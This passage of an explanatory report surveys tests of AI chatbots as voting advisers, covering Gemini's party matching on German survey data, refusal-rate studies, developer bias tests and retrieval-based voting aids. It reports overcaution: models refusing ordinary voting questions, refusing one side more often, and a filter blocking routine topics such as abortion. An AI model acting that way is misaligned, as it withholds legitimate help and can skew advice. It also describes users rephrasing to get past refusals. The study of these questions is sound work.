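The factual errors are easier to judge. Copilot placed a town in the wrong constituency. ChatGPT and Meta AI named candidates who did not match the actual lists. Gemini offered names that might "usually" appear in one constituency, including Hefin David, the area's former member, who had died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was running elsewhere. Claude wrote that Rhun ap Iorwerth had led Plaid Cymru "until recently", though he was still its leader, and Meta AI misrepresented the Liberal Democrats' income tax plans. Many other candidate lists were correct but incomplete.

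All six chatbots described the new voting system accurately, and several explained which matters the Senedd does not control. This is consistent with the amount of text available on each topic. Many websites explain a new voting system, while only a few pages may list a single constituency's candidates in the last weeks before the vote, alongside older pages that name the previous candidates. Google and Microsoft responded that their chatbots encourage users to check the details. That is sensible advice for a list of candidates, which anyone can look up, but it is of little use to Lauren, who has nothing to check a party recommendation against.

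### What each design can establish

| | Japan | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or chatbots | 5, then 4 newer ones | 2 | 6 |
| Description of the voter | Sex, place and at most one opinion | All of a party's positions | A short portrait |
| Repetition | About 300 replies per opinion and model | 10 replies per prompt | A few conversations |
| Known best match | Often a tie | Yes | Not for Lauren |

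One conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can put a town in the wrong constituency, but not how often it does, and it is poor evidence of why the chatbot recommended a party. Grok may have picked Reform UK because Lauren drives a lorry, because she rents, or by chance, in which case another run might have produced Labour. To find out whether her job was the reason, a tester would have to make Lauren a teacher, leave everything else unchanged, and run both versions many times.

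Varying profiles systematically makes this possible on a large scale. With about 300 replies to each opinion, chance typically moves a party's share by 3 points or less, so it can't explain a rise of 98 points. The comparison between men and women uses all the replies, so Miyazaki and Hall could detect a difference of 4 points in Grok. With only ten replies, one correct answer is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Ten replies were still enough for the Hungarian test to establish its largest difference, between Gemini's ten correct answers for the Fidesz voter and its one correct answer for the Tisza voter.

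Miyazaki and Hall wrote only one version of each opinion, so their thousands of replies cover only 24 pieces of text. More repetitions would not show whether a different way of opposing nuclear power would lead to a different party. Voters also ask questions that an experimenter would be unlikely to write. In a test described in EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, the supposed voter asked whom to choose to stop Brussels from taking away two extra monthly pension payments. A chatbot has to address the claim about Brussels before it can say anything useful about the parties.

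As in the Dutch test, the invented voters are simpler than real ones. The Japanese voters have at most one opinion, and the Hungarian voters agree with a single party on everything, so neither test required a chatbot to decide which of a voter's disagreements with the parties mattered most.

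## A test on the survey answers of 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested how a chatbot advises real voters, whose views seldom match one party's on everything. They took the answers of 6,022 people from the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey of voters after the February 2025 federal election, and asked Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster models, which party each person should vote for. The survey also recorded how these people had voted, so the researchers could compare the advice with those votes as well as with a benchmark match.

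### What Gemini received

The survey covered three issues: taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. Respondents rated their position on each issue from 1 to 11 and its importance to them from 1 to 5. Gemini therefore received six numbers per voter. The researchers withheld age, gender, education and class from Gemini and added them back only for the analysis.

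The researchers uploaded the voters' survey answers in tables of 20 rows. German voters have two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party, and the researchers told Gemini to treat each row as a person asking for guidance on the party vote. Gemini had to fill in the last column with a single party name and write nothing else. The researchers did not ask it to search the web.

Atkinson and Saproza calculated the benchmark match with the distance formula worked through earlier, using the importance ratings as issue weights. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the latest in a series that dates back to 1999 (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). The match included seven parties, counting the CDU/CSU as one.

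### Congruence gained and congruence missed

Political scientists call the agreement between a voter and a party congruence. Here it is simply the party's score under the formula. Atkinson and Saproza derive two measures from it:

congruence gained = score of the recommended party − score of the party the voter chose

congruence missed = best score of any party − score of the recommended party

Suppose the voter from the earlier example, who cared most about the second issue, had voted for party B.

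| Advice | Score | Gained | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | −12 | 3 | 1 |
| Party B | −15 | 0 | 4 |
| Party C | −11 | 4 | 0 |

If the model advises A, she gains 3 and misses 1. The two numbers always add up to the difference in congruence between her actual vote and her best option, which is 4 here. Congruence gained is negative when the advice is worse than the vote, but congruence missed is never negative.

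### Better than the vote, but often not the best match

For just over half of the voters, Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It named the party they had voted for in just over a third of cases, and one further from their views in about 12%. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance.

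This test is fairly easy to pass. People also vote for reasons outside the three issues, such as pensions, a candidate for chancellor or the wish to keep another party out of government. Gemini had no information about those reasons, and the formula leaves them out too, so any adviser that considers the three issues will "improve" many votes. The effect is clearest among supporters of Die Linke and the BSW. With other characteristics held equal, their gains were 9 to 10 points larger than those of CDU/CSU voters, although Gemini hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. Recommending the SPD to a Die Linke voter counts as a success if the SPD is closer to her on taxes, immigration and climate, even if she chose Die Linke for its policy on rents. Atkinson and Saproza accept this limitation and call the measure an initial test.

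On congruence missed, the harder measure, Gemini named the benchmark match for 68% of the voters and a worse option for the other 32%. A random pick from seven parties would be right 14% of the time, so Gemini was clearly using the positions it was given. A formula applied to the same positions would be right every time.

Random variation between runs explains only part of the shortfall. When the researchers ran all 6,022 voters through Gemini again, 85% got the same party as in the first run, and 67% got the benchmark match. If Gemini had erred on a random set of voters each time, the two runs could have agreed for at most about 56% of voters (both right for 46%, and both giving the same wrong party for no more than 11%, before rounding). So Gemini mostly made the same mistakes with the same voters. Still, about one voter in seven got a different party the second time, despite identical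 answers.

### Where the extra AfD recommendations came from

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters. The benchmark recommended it to 19 or 20%, and just under 15% said they had voted for it. The party's real result was 20.8%, so either the survey reached too few AfD voters or some of them did not disclose their vote. That affects the comparison with actual votes but not the one with the benchmark, because Gemini and the benchmark used the same answers. By the benchmark's measure, at least three in ten of the people to whom Gemini recommended the AfD matched another party better.

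Die Linke, by contrast, was named too rarely. It was the best match for 5% of the voters, but Gemini named it to fewer than 2%, so at least 60% of the voters it suited best got a different party. Gemini also almost never named the BSW.

Most of the errors moved people between parties on the same side of the left-right divide. The AfD's extra matches came overwhelmingly from people whose benchmark match was the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most people whose benchmark match was Die Linke were matched with the SPD instead. The main exception was a sizeable group that Gemini moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. A good part of the small group whose benchmark match was the BSW, a party that is hard to place on either side, also went to the AfD.

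Under the formula, an error within a bloc counts as smaller, but I would not call it harmless here, because the CDU/CSU governs and all the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD.

 Voters who lean conservative would notice the difference.

Atkinson and Saproza offer several explanations. One is that the AfD may appear more often in the training text than Die Linke and the BSW because journalists and academics have given it so much attention. That could account for the missing small parties, but the CDU and the SPD have surely had at least as much coverage over the years, so frequency alone would not explain why CDU voters are matched to the AfD.

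Gemini may also have followed the directional theory of voting, in which people prefer the party that takes the strongest position on their side of an issue, even if another party is nearer to their own view. For example, a voter might be at 9 on immigration, with one party at 8, another at 11, and the middle of the scale at 6. The first party is nearer, but a directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the middle by each party's distance from it. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first party and 3 × 5 = 15 for the second, so the voter prefers the second. This rule would produce extra AfD recommendations, but it should also have led Gemini to recommend the more radical left-wing parties to left-wing voters, and Gemini recommended the SPD to them instead.

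The explanation that fits best is that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. Atkinson and Saproza give the example that if Gemini places the CDU/CSU in a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do, it will match voters who want tighter rules with the AfD. The main shifts are all to the right, from Die Linke to the SPD, from the SPD to the CDU/CSU, and from the CDU/CSU to the AfD. Gemini would produce this pattern if it placed most parties somewhat too far to the left, or read the voters' numbers as somewhat too far to the right. Asking it to place the seven parties on the same three scales would be a simple way to check. Batzner and colleagues had already found that models were least accurate about the SPD and the CDU/CSU.

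In this test, the surplus went to the far right and the far left lost out, even though models sided with left-wing parties on most Wahl-O-Mat statements in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*. This does not fit a simple account in which left-leaning models steer voters to the left. A model with left-wing views might mistake ordinary conservatives for AfD supporters, but this study did not test that explanation because it never asked Gemini for its own answers.

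### Who would gain most

The most hopeful result is that voters who know little about politics were predicted to gain more. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. These figures control for age, gender, class and the party people had voted for.

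Gemini's advice, measured by congruence missed, was about equally good at every level of interest and education, and only slightly worse for older voters. The less interested and less educated gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated views. That is what one would hope for from voting advice, and it is the best evidence so far that a chatbot could help the people whom voting advice applications tend not to reach.

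The differences are modest, though. Each step up in education lowered the gain by 1.6, or about a third of a scale point on one very important issue. All the voters' characteristics together, including the party they chose, accounted for only 9% of the variation in gains.

Part of the pattern may also come from the survey itself, because people who rarely think about politics tend to give less stable answers. Suppose such a voter picks 9 on immigration but would have picked 5 a week later. Her vote then looks like a poor fit for her views, and Gemini's recommendation, which is based on the 9, appears to be a better one. Asking the same people the same questions twice would show how much of the 43% is due to unstable answers.

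The benefit also depends on whether these voters ask at all. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study from North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, cites research in which German users of generative AI tended to be young, male, better paid and better educated. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found a similar profile among users of voting advice applications. According to the regulator's summary of its own survey of 2,009 chatbot users, 24% used chatbots to look for political information.

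### How far the result carries

Atkinson and Saproza conclude that Gemini can broadly do the job of a tool such as the Wahl-O-Mat, but that its recommendations have biases that are extremely difficult to trace. They argue that this lack of transparency undermines the recommendations' democratic value. At worst, they write, such models could nudge voters towards the "right" parties while appearing neutral.

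The second half of this is well supported, but the first half is harder to judge because the study never compared Gemini with the Wahl-O-Mat. The benchmark it used instead covers only three broad issues and takes the parties' positions from experts rather than from the parties themselves. To justify this benchmark, Atkinson and Saproza cite Gatti, who found only a moderate match between expert-based measures and those from a voting advice application, although Da Silva and colleagues found a closer match for the party positions alone. A real voting advice application might therefore have agreed with Gemini on some of its 32% of misses and disagreed with it on some of its hits. It would help to know how often the Wahl-O-Mat and the expert benchmark agree about the same voter, because Gemini's 68% is respectable if they agree 70% of the time but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

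Grouping the voters into tables of 20 is another weakness. Atkinson and Saproza chose this as a compromise because a separate request for each voter would have taken too long and a single table would have been too demanding. But a model that fills in 20 rows at once may compare neighbouring voters or carry one row's answer over to the next. Shuffling the voters into new tables for the second run would have tested for this.

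The description of the data also leaves some questions open. The 354 files, with 20 voters in each, would cover 7,080 voters, which matches neither the 7,337 people in the survey nor the 6,022 in the analysis. The list of columns kept for the files includes the party each person voted for, although the researchers state elsewhere that Gemini saw only preferences and priorities. Gemini is very unlikely to have copied the votes, since it named the same party for only about a third of the voters. The researchers also reversed the tax scale, so that high numbers meant lower taxes. If the files had kept the original direction, Gemini would have mistaken supporters of the welfare state for supporters of tax cuts. A match of 68% makes this unlikely, but someone would need to check the files to be sure.

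The study covers one model, and Atkinson and Saproza want others to repeat it with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Those models may well err in a different direction. Von der Heyde and colleagues had an older ChatGPT model predict how Germans voted in 2017 from their social background and party loyalties, and it overestimated the vote for Die Linke, the party Gemini neglected. The two results do not contradict each other, because predicting a vote is a different task from advising on one, but they are a reason not to treat Gemini's pattern as typical.

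This test differs from ordinary use most in the form of the question, since people don't tell a chatbot that they are at 8 on immigration with an importance of 4. In March and April 2026, Landesanstalt für Medien NRW asked 2,009 participants to use a built-in chatbot to learn about a political topic of their choice. In their first message, 59% wrote one complete question and 27% a few keywords, such as "Iran Krieg" (Iran war). Only about 6% wrote more than one sentence. By the third follow-up, just 14% of the messages took the topic any further. These participants were looking for information rather than a party, and someone who wants voting advice may well write more. But a chatbot that needs positions and priorities on even three issues will usually have to ask for them, and do so early, before the user loses interest. Atkinson and Saproza instructed Gemini not to ask any questions, so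 their results show how well it matches a voter who has already supplied everything the formula needs.

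## Whether chatbots refuse to recommend a party

Atkinson and Saproza made Gemini name a party for every voter, but developers can train or instruct a chatbot to decline. The refusal rate, the percentage of voting questions on which a model declines to name a party or candidate, differs greatly between models. It also depends on how a tester words the question and which answers are allowed.

### What the developers say

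Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly", according to a company statement that Atkinson and Saproza quote. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms, contains no such rule. OpenAI now promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It says it designs the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them.

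The phrase "by default" matters because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern politics. The 2024 rule banned the recommendation itself, whereas the current policy is about how ChatGPT may influence a user. Telling a voter which candidate fits her own criteria seems compatible with the current policy. ChatGPT still told Adam Johnson in West Virginia that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, so the model retains some of the old caution.

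Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out standards for Claude, including avoiding unsolicited political opinions, giving balanced information and representing several perspectives where people disagree. One trait Anthropic has used in training reads, in part, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This guidance leaves open whether Claude may tell a voter which party is closest to her stated views, since a match is not an opinion about which party is better. The standards apply only on Anthropic's own platforms, so a company that builds a voting aid on Claude can set different ones.

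Less information is available about the other three developers. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in a quick test that Google's ordinary search still left out AI answers on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode responded. Google's election statement did not discuss political bias. According to Bernard, Mistral has election policies and some safeguards, but xAI has no clear election policy, and the San Francisco Standard reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, readily endorses candidates.

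### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
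- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

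OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political replies.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as for essays defending the Democrats' health policy and the Republicans'. A model scores well on even-handedness if it helps equally with both. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

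Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which could have introduced bias, though GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness ratings 92% of the time. A bigger weakness in the comparison between companies is that Anthropic tested its own models with the hidden instructions that Claude.ai uses, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

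Neither company describes a test question in which a voter asks whom to vote for. OpenAI's published examples are about policy and culture, and it left web search out of the test. Anthropic's closest category consists of questions about whether the model would support something. Its separate election tests check whether Claude declines harmful requests, helps with legitimate ones and searches the web when someone asks about the midterms. Anthropic could easily extend the paired design to voting advice by having a liberal and a conservative ask the same question and comparing how often each gets an answer.

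### An outside test with liberal and conservative voters

Jan Zilinsky, a political scientist at the Technical University of Munich, has run something close to that test. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* reports 1,440 replies from 12 models to six simulated American voters. Two voters described their social and economic views, one as liberal and the other as conservative. Two said they typically, "but not always", agreed with one party. The last two agreed with a party on the issues but disliked how it pursued its goals. Each voter asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Zilinsky put the question to each model ten times with the parties in each order. The models had to reply "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you".

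| Model | Named Democrats (of 120 replies) | Named Republicans (of 120 replies) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 20 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 22 | 65.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 19 | 56.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37 | 20 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 30 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 37 | 37.5 |
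| Qwen 3 14B | 38 | 47 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 50 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54 | 58 | 6.7 |

No model recommended the party a voter leaned against. Half the prompts leaned Democratic and half leaned Republican, so every gap between the Democratic and Republican columns comes from uneven refusal. Llama and Mistral answered Democratic-leaning voters much more often, while Qwen and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered Republican-leaning ones more often. In total, the models recommended Democrats 361 times and Republicans 339 times.

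Gemini 3 Flash had the most lopsided results, naming Democrats in 8.3% of its replies and Republicans in none, but the evidence is thin. The 8.3% amounts to ten replies, and Zilinsky ran each prompt ten times with the models' randomness set to zero, so all ten could be near-identical answers to a single prompt. The evidence that the model refuses to name Republicans is stronger, since it declined all 60 times a Republican-leaning voter asked.

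The models refused much less often when the voter's leaning was clear. They declined to answer the plainly liberal voter 5.8% of the time and the plainly conservative voter 11.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of those refusals. The rate rose to between 56% and 64% for voters who typically agreed with one party, and to between 84% and 88% for dissatisfied voters. GPT-5.2 seems to have answered almost no one except the plainly liberal and plainly conservative voters.

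The test is easy because each voter had already more or less named a party. The reported 100% accuracy also includes 69 recommendations to the dissatisfied voters, although Zilinsky's design lists refusal as the expected answer for them.

Refusal rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 65% of the time in Zilinsky's test but only 3% of the time in Anthropic's, which asked for essays and analysis rather than a choice of party. Gemini 3 Flash almost always declined in Zilinsky's test, but it produced recommendations for thousands of German voters in Atkinson and Saproza's study, where the instructions gave it no way to decline. Zilinsky's instructions offered refusal as one of three permitted replies and ruled out any middle course, such as comparing the parties without choosing. He also used the developers' APIs, not the consumer apps. The newest models in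 his test date from December 2025.

### Voters without a clear party

Refusal matters more when the voter has no obvious party. In a January talk, *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, Zilinsky (2026) presented results for two such groups. For voters torn between the parties, such as someone economically conservative but socially liberal, the models recommended Democrats in 42% of replies and Republicans in 34%. For voters who agreed with neither party, considered both equally bad or felt politically homeless, they recommended Democrats in 27.9% of replies and Republicans in 15.1%. Six models leaned significantly towards Democrats with this second group, while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans.

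If all the other replies were refusals, the models declined to choose for about a quarter of the torn voters but well over half the time when a voter typically agreed with one party. A sensible policy would do nearly the opposite, because someone who agrees with neither party has given the model nothing to match, so any consistent preference in the answers must come from the model or the wording.

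In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall found that their five main models refused more selectively, at rates between 0 and 20.2%, and mostly when voters had stated no opinion. But the researchers had told the models to choose one of eleven parties, so the rates are not comparable with Zilinsky's.

### How voters get past a refusal

A chatbot that declines at first often makes a recommendation after follow-up questions, as BBC Wales journalists found. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes the same pattern with American voters in 2026. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked it to find respected progressive groups and help her work out strategic options, and said she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude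 advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in his state's primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger. McQue (2026) also reported shortly before the midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates.

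Both voters supplied a standard for choosing, which the first question lacked, so these answers were not simply failures of a safeguard. Under OpenAI's current policy at least, ChatGPT may well be right to answer once it has such a standard. Taylor's case is harder to defend because Claude went beyond matching and gave tactical advice. The top two candidates advanced from that primary, so a vote meant to keep Pratt out helped most if it went to whichever of the two women was more likely to come third. Claude's advice was sound only if that was Bass, and in the end both advanced.

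In the Hungarian test, Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes declined to decide for the user but then produced an analysis that steered the user anyway. Counting every answer that opens with a refusal as a refusal would therefore overstate how often voters get no advice.

### Whether refusing is the right policy

The case for refusing rests mainly on scale. A friend who misjudges the parties misleads a few people, whereas a chatbot repeats its mistake with everyone who asks a similar question. In Atkinson and Saproza's second run, Gemini mostly erred on the same voters again. A voter who gets no recommendation at least knows that she still has to choose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might reinforce a voter's existing leanings, so that people become more confident without necessarily learning more. Robert Siebelink, a Californian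 who filled out his ballot with Claude in under half an hour, called it the most informed voting he had ever done, which may be true, but his confidence isn't evidence of it.

This argument weakens as chatbots improve. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He also urged people to consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching every contest on their ballot.

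Refusals can also favor one party. Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives ask a chatbot which party suits them. If it answers half of the liberals and none of the conservatives, the Democrats get 500 recommendations and the Republicans get none, even though every answer is correct. Bernard doubts that refusing political questions is a symptom of bias. His doubt is reasonable when a model refuses everyone, but not when it refuses one side more often. The imbalance will change few votes among committed partisans, but more among people who are still deciding.

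If politically experienced users can get around a refusal, the safeguard withholds help mainly from less experienced ones. Taylor knew to ask for progressive groups, and Johnson knew that a voting record would reveal a libertarian. Someone who follows politics less closely is probably less able to rephrase the question and more likely to accept the first refusal. In the German simulation, these voters stood to gain the most from advice.

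### Alternatives to refusing

A chatbot could refer the voter to a voting advice application. This works where a good one exists, as in Germany or the Netherlands, and gives the voter advice based on a published method. It does little for someone facing dozens of local contests in Los Angeles. OpenAI's and Anthropic's referrals for the United States draw on the non-profit Democracy Works and cover practical matters such as registration and polling places, not which candidate fits a voter's views.

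A chatbot that describes all the parties avoids choosing one, but it still selects what to include. When German chatbots tried this, they left out whole parties. Including everyone also has drawbacks in a contest such as California's primary for governor, which had 61 candidates. Velez warns that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. When Adam Johnson used ChatGPT, it handled a gap in the available information well, saying that one Senate candidate had published less detail on immigration and that it had therefore not assumed she held the usual Democratic positions.

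Matching without a recommendation comes closest to what the Wahl-O-Mat does. The chatbot asks for the voter's views and priorities, then reports how well each party fits. This is still a form of advice, but telling a voter "party A is closest to you on these three issues" is more honest than telling them "vote for party A", because it states what the comparison covers and the voter can reject the premise. Matching can still identify the wrong party as the closest, as the percentage matches in the Liberties test often did.

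On balance, matching voters to parties by their stated views is a better default than always refusing, provided the chatbot takes the parties' positions from documents the voter can check. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, did roughly this for a school board election when he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. If a voter has given no views, the chatbot should still refuse to name a party, but asking what she cares about would help her more than replying "I cannot assist you".

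## AI voting aids built for elections, and experiments with their users

Developers have built voting aids that take the parties' positions from documents a voter can check. These tools usually retrieve text from a fixed collection, mainly the parties' election programmes.

### How a retrieval-based voting aid works

Five students from Munich and Cambridge built one such tool, wahl.chat, for the German federal election of February 2025. The software for a tool of this kind cuts each party's programme into short passages in advance. It typically converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a voter asks whether the FDP would allow new gas boilers, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages in the FDP's programme with the closest numbers. It then gives the model the question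 and those passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages and link to them. According to the Technical University of Munich's page *Wahl.chat*, the tool uses GPT-4o to write the answers and adds news sources through the search service Perplexity.

This prevents several of the errors described so far. A new party's programme is in the collection even if the model's training ended before the party existed, which would have helped Tisza in Hungary. The software can also fetch the same number of passages for every party, so a party gains nothing by publishing more than its rivals. A tool that also searches the web, as wahl.chat does, partly loses this advantage. A voter who doubts an answer can follow the link and read the passage.

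The search can still miss the right passage, especially if the programme uses different words from the voter. If the programme does not address the question, the model may guess from whatever passages it received. The model may also misread the right passage. A tester can distinguish search errors from reading errors by giving the model the ideal passage and checking whether it still gets the party's position wrong. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) used this design with two models from the French company Mistral AI and the euandi questionnaire for that year's European election. The models predicted each party's answers under four conditions: from memory alone, after a staged conversation meant to bring up what they knew, with a web search, and with the ideal passage.

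Retrieval also doesn't provide a rule for matching voters with parties or candidates. A tool can report every position correctly and still rely on the model to rank a voter's concerns by importance.

### Two German tools against the Wahl-O-Mat

The most detailed test of such tools is *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, in which a team based mainly in Dortmund examined wahl.chat and a second tool, WAHLWEISE, in the weeks before the 2025 election. WAHLWEISE dates from the 2024 state elections in eastern Germany and combines retrieval with Meta's Llama model. Its website promised users they could be sure of voting for "the party that truly represents your interests".

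Neither tool was used nearly as much as the Wahl-O-Mat, which people used 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election, according to Zhu and colleagues. TUM's article *wahl.chat*, from the last days of the campaign, reports that the tool had more than 150,000 users and was funded only by donations.

The Dortmund team first tested general models, since a voting tool might inherit the political leaning of the model it is built on. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models leaned left, as in the other questionnaire tests. But to get clear answers, the researchers had to tell one DeepSeek model to play a voter and sometimes tell GPT-4o to behave like a human, so the scores partly reflect the roles the models were given.

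They then asked the two voting aids for the positions of five parties (SPD, Greens, FDP, CDU/CSU and AfD) on all 38 statements. For each party and statement, they asked once whether the party was neutral, in favour or against, and once only whether it agreed or not. They compared the replies to these 380 questions per tool with the answers the parties themselves had given to the Wahl-O-Mat.

wahl.chat gave a different answer from the party's in 25% of cases. The share was highest for the Greens, at 32%, and lowest for the AfD, at 21%, so the errors don't obviously follow the left-wing lean of the underlying model. In 5.5% of cases, or 21 of the 380, the tool gave the opposite of the party's answer. The other deviations, close to four-fifths of the total, had "neutral" on one side, either because the tool found no clear position where the party had one or because it found one where the party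 had answered "neutral".

The opposite answers are the more serious failures, and one published example shows how they arise. The FDP agrees that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. But wahl.chat replied that the party might be against this, because its programme favours climate-friendly heating and openness to all technologies. When the question required a yes or no, the reply began with "No" and then gave the same reasoning, including the "might", which a voter who reads only the first word will miss.

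The wording of a question could also reverse the answer. When asked one way about facial recognition at railway stations, wahl.chat replied that the AfD rejected it and wanted surveillance kept to a minimum. When the question was worded the other way, it replied that the AfD wanted modern search technology and electronic surveillance for the federal police, which could include facial recognition. A party's programme can easily contain sentences that support either answer, so the reply depends on which of them the search returns.

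WAHLWEISE did much worse, matching the party's answer in only 46% of cases overall and in no more than half for any party. It tended to call parties neutral when given the three-way question and to have them disagree when given the yes-or-no question. Of the 190 combinations of party and statement, 99 changed from "agree" or "neutral" under the first wording to "disagree" under the second, and none changed from "disagree" to another answer. This is probably because the tool treated the lack of a relevant passage as a "no".

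Suppose a tool used wahl.chat's version of the party positions in the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, for a user who answers every statement and double-weights none. If the errors are independent and help a party as often as they hurt it, they typically shift each party's score by about 5 percentage points and the gap between two parties by about 7 points. The two best-placed parties in the agency's worked example were less than 6 points apart, so an error rate of 25% can easily change which party comes first, even though most of the errors are only one step.

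### Whether the Wahl-O-Mat is a fair yardstick

The makers of the two tools don't seem to have replied publicly to the study. But Martin Schiele, who helped start WAHLWEISE and runs the AI company AIUI in Thuringia, has described a problem that affects how to interpret it. He says in heise online's *Electorally* that his team first used the Wahl-O-Mat's questions as a guide and "didn't always find a concrete answer in the manifestos". Parties answer the Wahl-O-Mat's questions directly, but their manifestos don't have to cover the same points.

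In one of the study's examples, the Greens told the Wahl-O-Mat that Germany should push to abolish the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Their programme, as wahl.chat quoted it, supports the Commission's talks with China on dumping and backs countervailing duties where they are needed. wahl.chat first replied that the Greens were probably against abolishing the tariffs. Two days later it replied that the documents contained no explicit position. TU Dortmund (2025), in its press release on the study, counts both replies as wrong. Neither matches the party's Wahl-O-Mat answer, which is the benchmark, but the second may well describe the programme accurately, and it is the reply one would want from a tool that answers only from its sources.

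The figures of 25% and 54% therefore reflect both gaps in the programmes and failures of the tools. The scoring makes the two harder to separate, because the researchers counted WAHLWEISE's refusals and its complaints of missing context as "neutral". Separating them would require reading each programme and marking which of the 38 statements it settles.

That would not resolve all of WAHLWEISE's problems. The SPD's programme commits the party to continued military support for Ukraine, yet the tool found no clear position under one wording and reported that the party disagreed under the other. In another case, the tool assigned a position where it should have given none. The CDU/CSU had answered "neutral" on restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure. WAHLWEISE first reported agreement, because the party wanted modern working-time rules and so might be open to restrictions,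 and then reported disagreement, because it found no sign of such a plan.

wahl.chat faces a further question of neutrality that a comparison of positions can't settle. Besides reporting what the parties want, it compares their promises with their votes in parliament and uses news reports to judge whether the promises are realistic. Voters can reasonably want to know whether a tax cut is affordable. But the tool's guidelines promise to present party positions "objectively and without evaluation", and a judgement of feasibility is an evaluation. If the tool were stricter with one party's promises than with another's, it could favour a party while getting all the positions right.

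When the team repeated a few checks between 18 and 21 February, they could not reproduce all of their earlier results, particularly with wahl.chat. The makers may have updated the tool, the underlying services may have changed, or the difference may have been chance. This is itself a problem for voters, because a tool that changes during the last week of a campaign gives different people different information. The researchers concluded that such tools were not yet reliable enough and called for certification, though they also saw value in letting voters explore a subject in more depth than the Wahl-O-Mat allows.

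### Questions designed to mislead the tool

WAHLWEISE had a filter that blocked questions containing certain terms. It blocked the Wahl-O-Mat's statement on the legality of abortion for every party, although this is an ordinary topic to ask about before an election. The researchers also asked for the parties' stance on each of 54 terms from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence service, most of which the tool should presumably avoid. WAHLWEISE blocked 43, replied that it lacked context for nine and answered two.

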